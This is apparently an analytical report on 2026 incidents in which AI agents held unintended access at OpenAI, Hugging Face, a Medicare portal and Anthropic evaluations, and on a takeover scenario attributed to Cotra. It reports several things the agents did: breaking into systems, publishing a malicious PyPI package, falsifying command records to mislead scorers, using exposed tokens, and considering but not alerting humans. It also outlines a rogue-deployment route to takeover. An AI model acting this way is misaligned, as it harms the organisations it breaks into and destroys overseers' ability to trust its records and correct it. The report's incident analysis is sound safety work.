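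Agents also passed on their work, so a project could last much longer than any single agent's access. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then directed hundreds of others. In the theory section, a commenter doubted that an AI could rely on its successors to cooperate. These agents cooperated easily, but nearly all of them were copies of one model, which OpenAI had trained to work with other agents. AIs with different goals might behave differently.

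### Cases that people noticed late

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access went undetected until August, six to eleven weeks later, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. These dates don't show how long the agent could have kept using the portal.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly, the earliest in April. The news agency Anadolu reported that one of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code that programmers download. The package ran on 15 systems.

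A package like this can go on doing harm after the model has lost its access. Even if someone shuts off the model, programmers can keep downloading the package until somebody takes it down, and people still have to clean each system that has run it. In this respect the package resembles a virus in an epidemic, except that people can delete software and can, at least in principle, find out which machines have run it.

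The table lists the two periods of access inside OpenAI separately from the break-in at Hugging Face, because different people ended each one.

| Case | Time with access | Time until people noticed | Time until somebody cut off access | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April | Nine seconds were enough | Too late to stop the deletion | Too late to matter | A 30-hour outage, with the data recovered later |
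| OpenAI's Artifactory, first compromise | 26 June to 5 July | 1 day | 9 days | Possibly a trained habit of seeking such routes |
| OpenAI's systems, second compromise | 8 to 20 July | 11 days | 12 days | Key material, which later agents used on 19 July |
| Hugging Face production | 11 to 13 July | About 2 days | About 2.4 days | Copies of private code and benchmark solutions |
| Medicare portal | From 18 June | 6 to 11 weeks | Unclear | Unclear |
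| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | Disclosed after 3 to 4 months | Unclear | A malicious package that had run on 15 systems |

These periods are long compared with the time many harmful actions need. Under the constant-rate model, an action needing a week would succeed about 5% of the time if access lasted 2.4 days on average, as at Hugging Face, and 56% of the time if it lasted 12 days on average, as in the second compromise at OpenAI. It would succeed at least 85% of the time if an agent could, on average, keep using a system for the six weeks or more that the Medicare access went unnoticed. An action needing an hour would succeed at least 98% of the time in all three cases. One case is a poor guide to an average, so these numbers only illustrate how much the difference between days and weeks matters.

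### How close the July attack came to a takeover

When the investigators published their findings, Cotra compared the July attack with the typical publicly documented case of six months earlier, in which a single agent cheated by editing a test or reading an answer file. She thought the attack was more than halfway from that kind of case to a full AI takeover.

The takeover Cotra has in mind begins inside an AI company. Agents start a rogue deployment on the company's computers and weaken the systems that might detect it. As the company builds more capable models, the hidden agents recruit them. Meanwhile, the company hands over more of its work to AI, until the agents control it in practice. By then, governments and armies may depend on its systems too. Cotra expected that the best agents would probably be able to start such a deployment within about six months, which is a much weaker claim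 than predicting a takeover in that time.

Her route starts with borrowed access and depends on conversion. Two of the investigators' findings support her concern about it.

Agents learned to falsify the records of their own actions. On 9 July they found a way to add false output to the record of a command, and by the morning of 11 July one agent could make the record show a different command from the one the system ran. Wijk and colleagues found successful tampering in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All of it was small, obvious tests meant to fool a scorer that the agents imagined. But the investigators were reading the same transcripts, so the method could have misled people too, as similar tampering does in Shlegeris's datacentre story.

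The agents also did nothing to end the attack sooner. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few limited their own actions for ethical reasons. In all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

People ended the access each time and the damage stayed small, which counts against Cotra's reading. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. According to noze, the agents read an internal database without changing it, and a review found no unauthorised changes to the company's code. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' keys, some of those still running took the failure for a temporary fault and waited, and one posted a note that its key no longer worked. The agents did not behave like a group that could have kept control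 of Hugging Face's systems against people who wanted them back.

The defenders deserve only part of the credit for the small scale of the damage. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, before Hugging Face acted, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all of the main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended their runs but could not establish what it was. If those agents had kept going, Hugging Face would have faced a much larger attack for another day and a half.

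The agents also held back. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a mode that only simulates the result. One agent found a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's servers, but decided not to use it because of the ethical risk. Yet agents could alter some of these systems for more than a day, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so if the agents had wanted to destroy Hugging Face's data, they would have had time to try. The outcome would have depended on which copies they could not reach.

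The incident therefore makes a brief, destructive strike more worrying than the damage suggests. The evidence for Cotra's scenario is weaker, because that scenario requires agents to keep control while people are trying to remove them. The longest continuous access in the record is the 12 days inside OpenAI, which ended within about a day of the alert that led staff to investigate. The key material left behind came closest to lasting control, and it worked because nobody yet knew it was there.

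"More than halfway" also has no agreed scale. It could describe the agents' behaviour, which had become far more ambitious and better coordinated than in earlier cases. It could also describe the number of difficult steps completed, but the agents had not tried the two that seem hardest, hiding from people who are searching for them and running a company without its knowledge. Cotra would reply that these agents made little effort to hide from people, and that others which do might succeed. The July attack did not test that. She also fears that later groups of agents may hide so well that people never get such a clear warning again.

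The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their account, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flagged. They did not examine how far the agents had got into either company's systems, so the public depends on the two companies' own reports for that.

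### The cases nobody noticed

The table includes only cases that somebody noticed and disclosed. Outages are easier to notice than quiet use of somebody else's account, so the public record overrepresents strikes relative to long, hidden intrusions.

The distortion could be large. Suppose 120 incidents begin over six months. Half cause an outage that people notice the same day, and half are quiet intrusions that take a year to discover on average. At the end of the six months, people would know about all 60 outages but only about 13 intrusions, so quiet intrusions would seem to make up 18% of incidents instead of half. None of the 13 could have lasted longer than six months, so hidden access would also look shorter than it was.

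OpenAI's August report says that on 26 May, agents on an unrelated task found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed on the internet. The agents used the tokens to create a repository on the site and, with one token, to run a program there that relayed web traffic. OpenAI found no connection between this smaller incident and the July break-in. The public learned of it three months later, in a report that OpenAI would have had no reason to write if the July agents had gone undetected.

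Companies also choose what to publish. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew while drafting that their report might discourage other AI developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of their choices of wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. A company that expects a damaging report has a reason not to ask for one, so some incidents that companies have noticed may also be missing.

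The record may leave out the fastest responses as well as the slowest, because a company has little reason to announce that its security team cut off an agent within minutes and nothing came of it. Nobody can therefore work out a typical withdrawal time from the record. It does show that AI agents have kept access nobody intended them to have for periods ranging from two days to more than a week, at companies with their own security staff.
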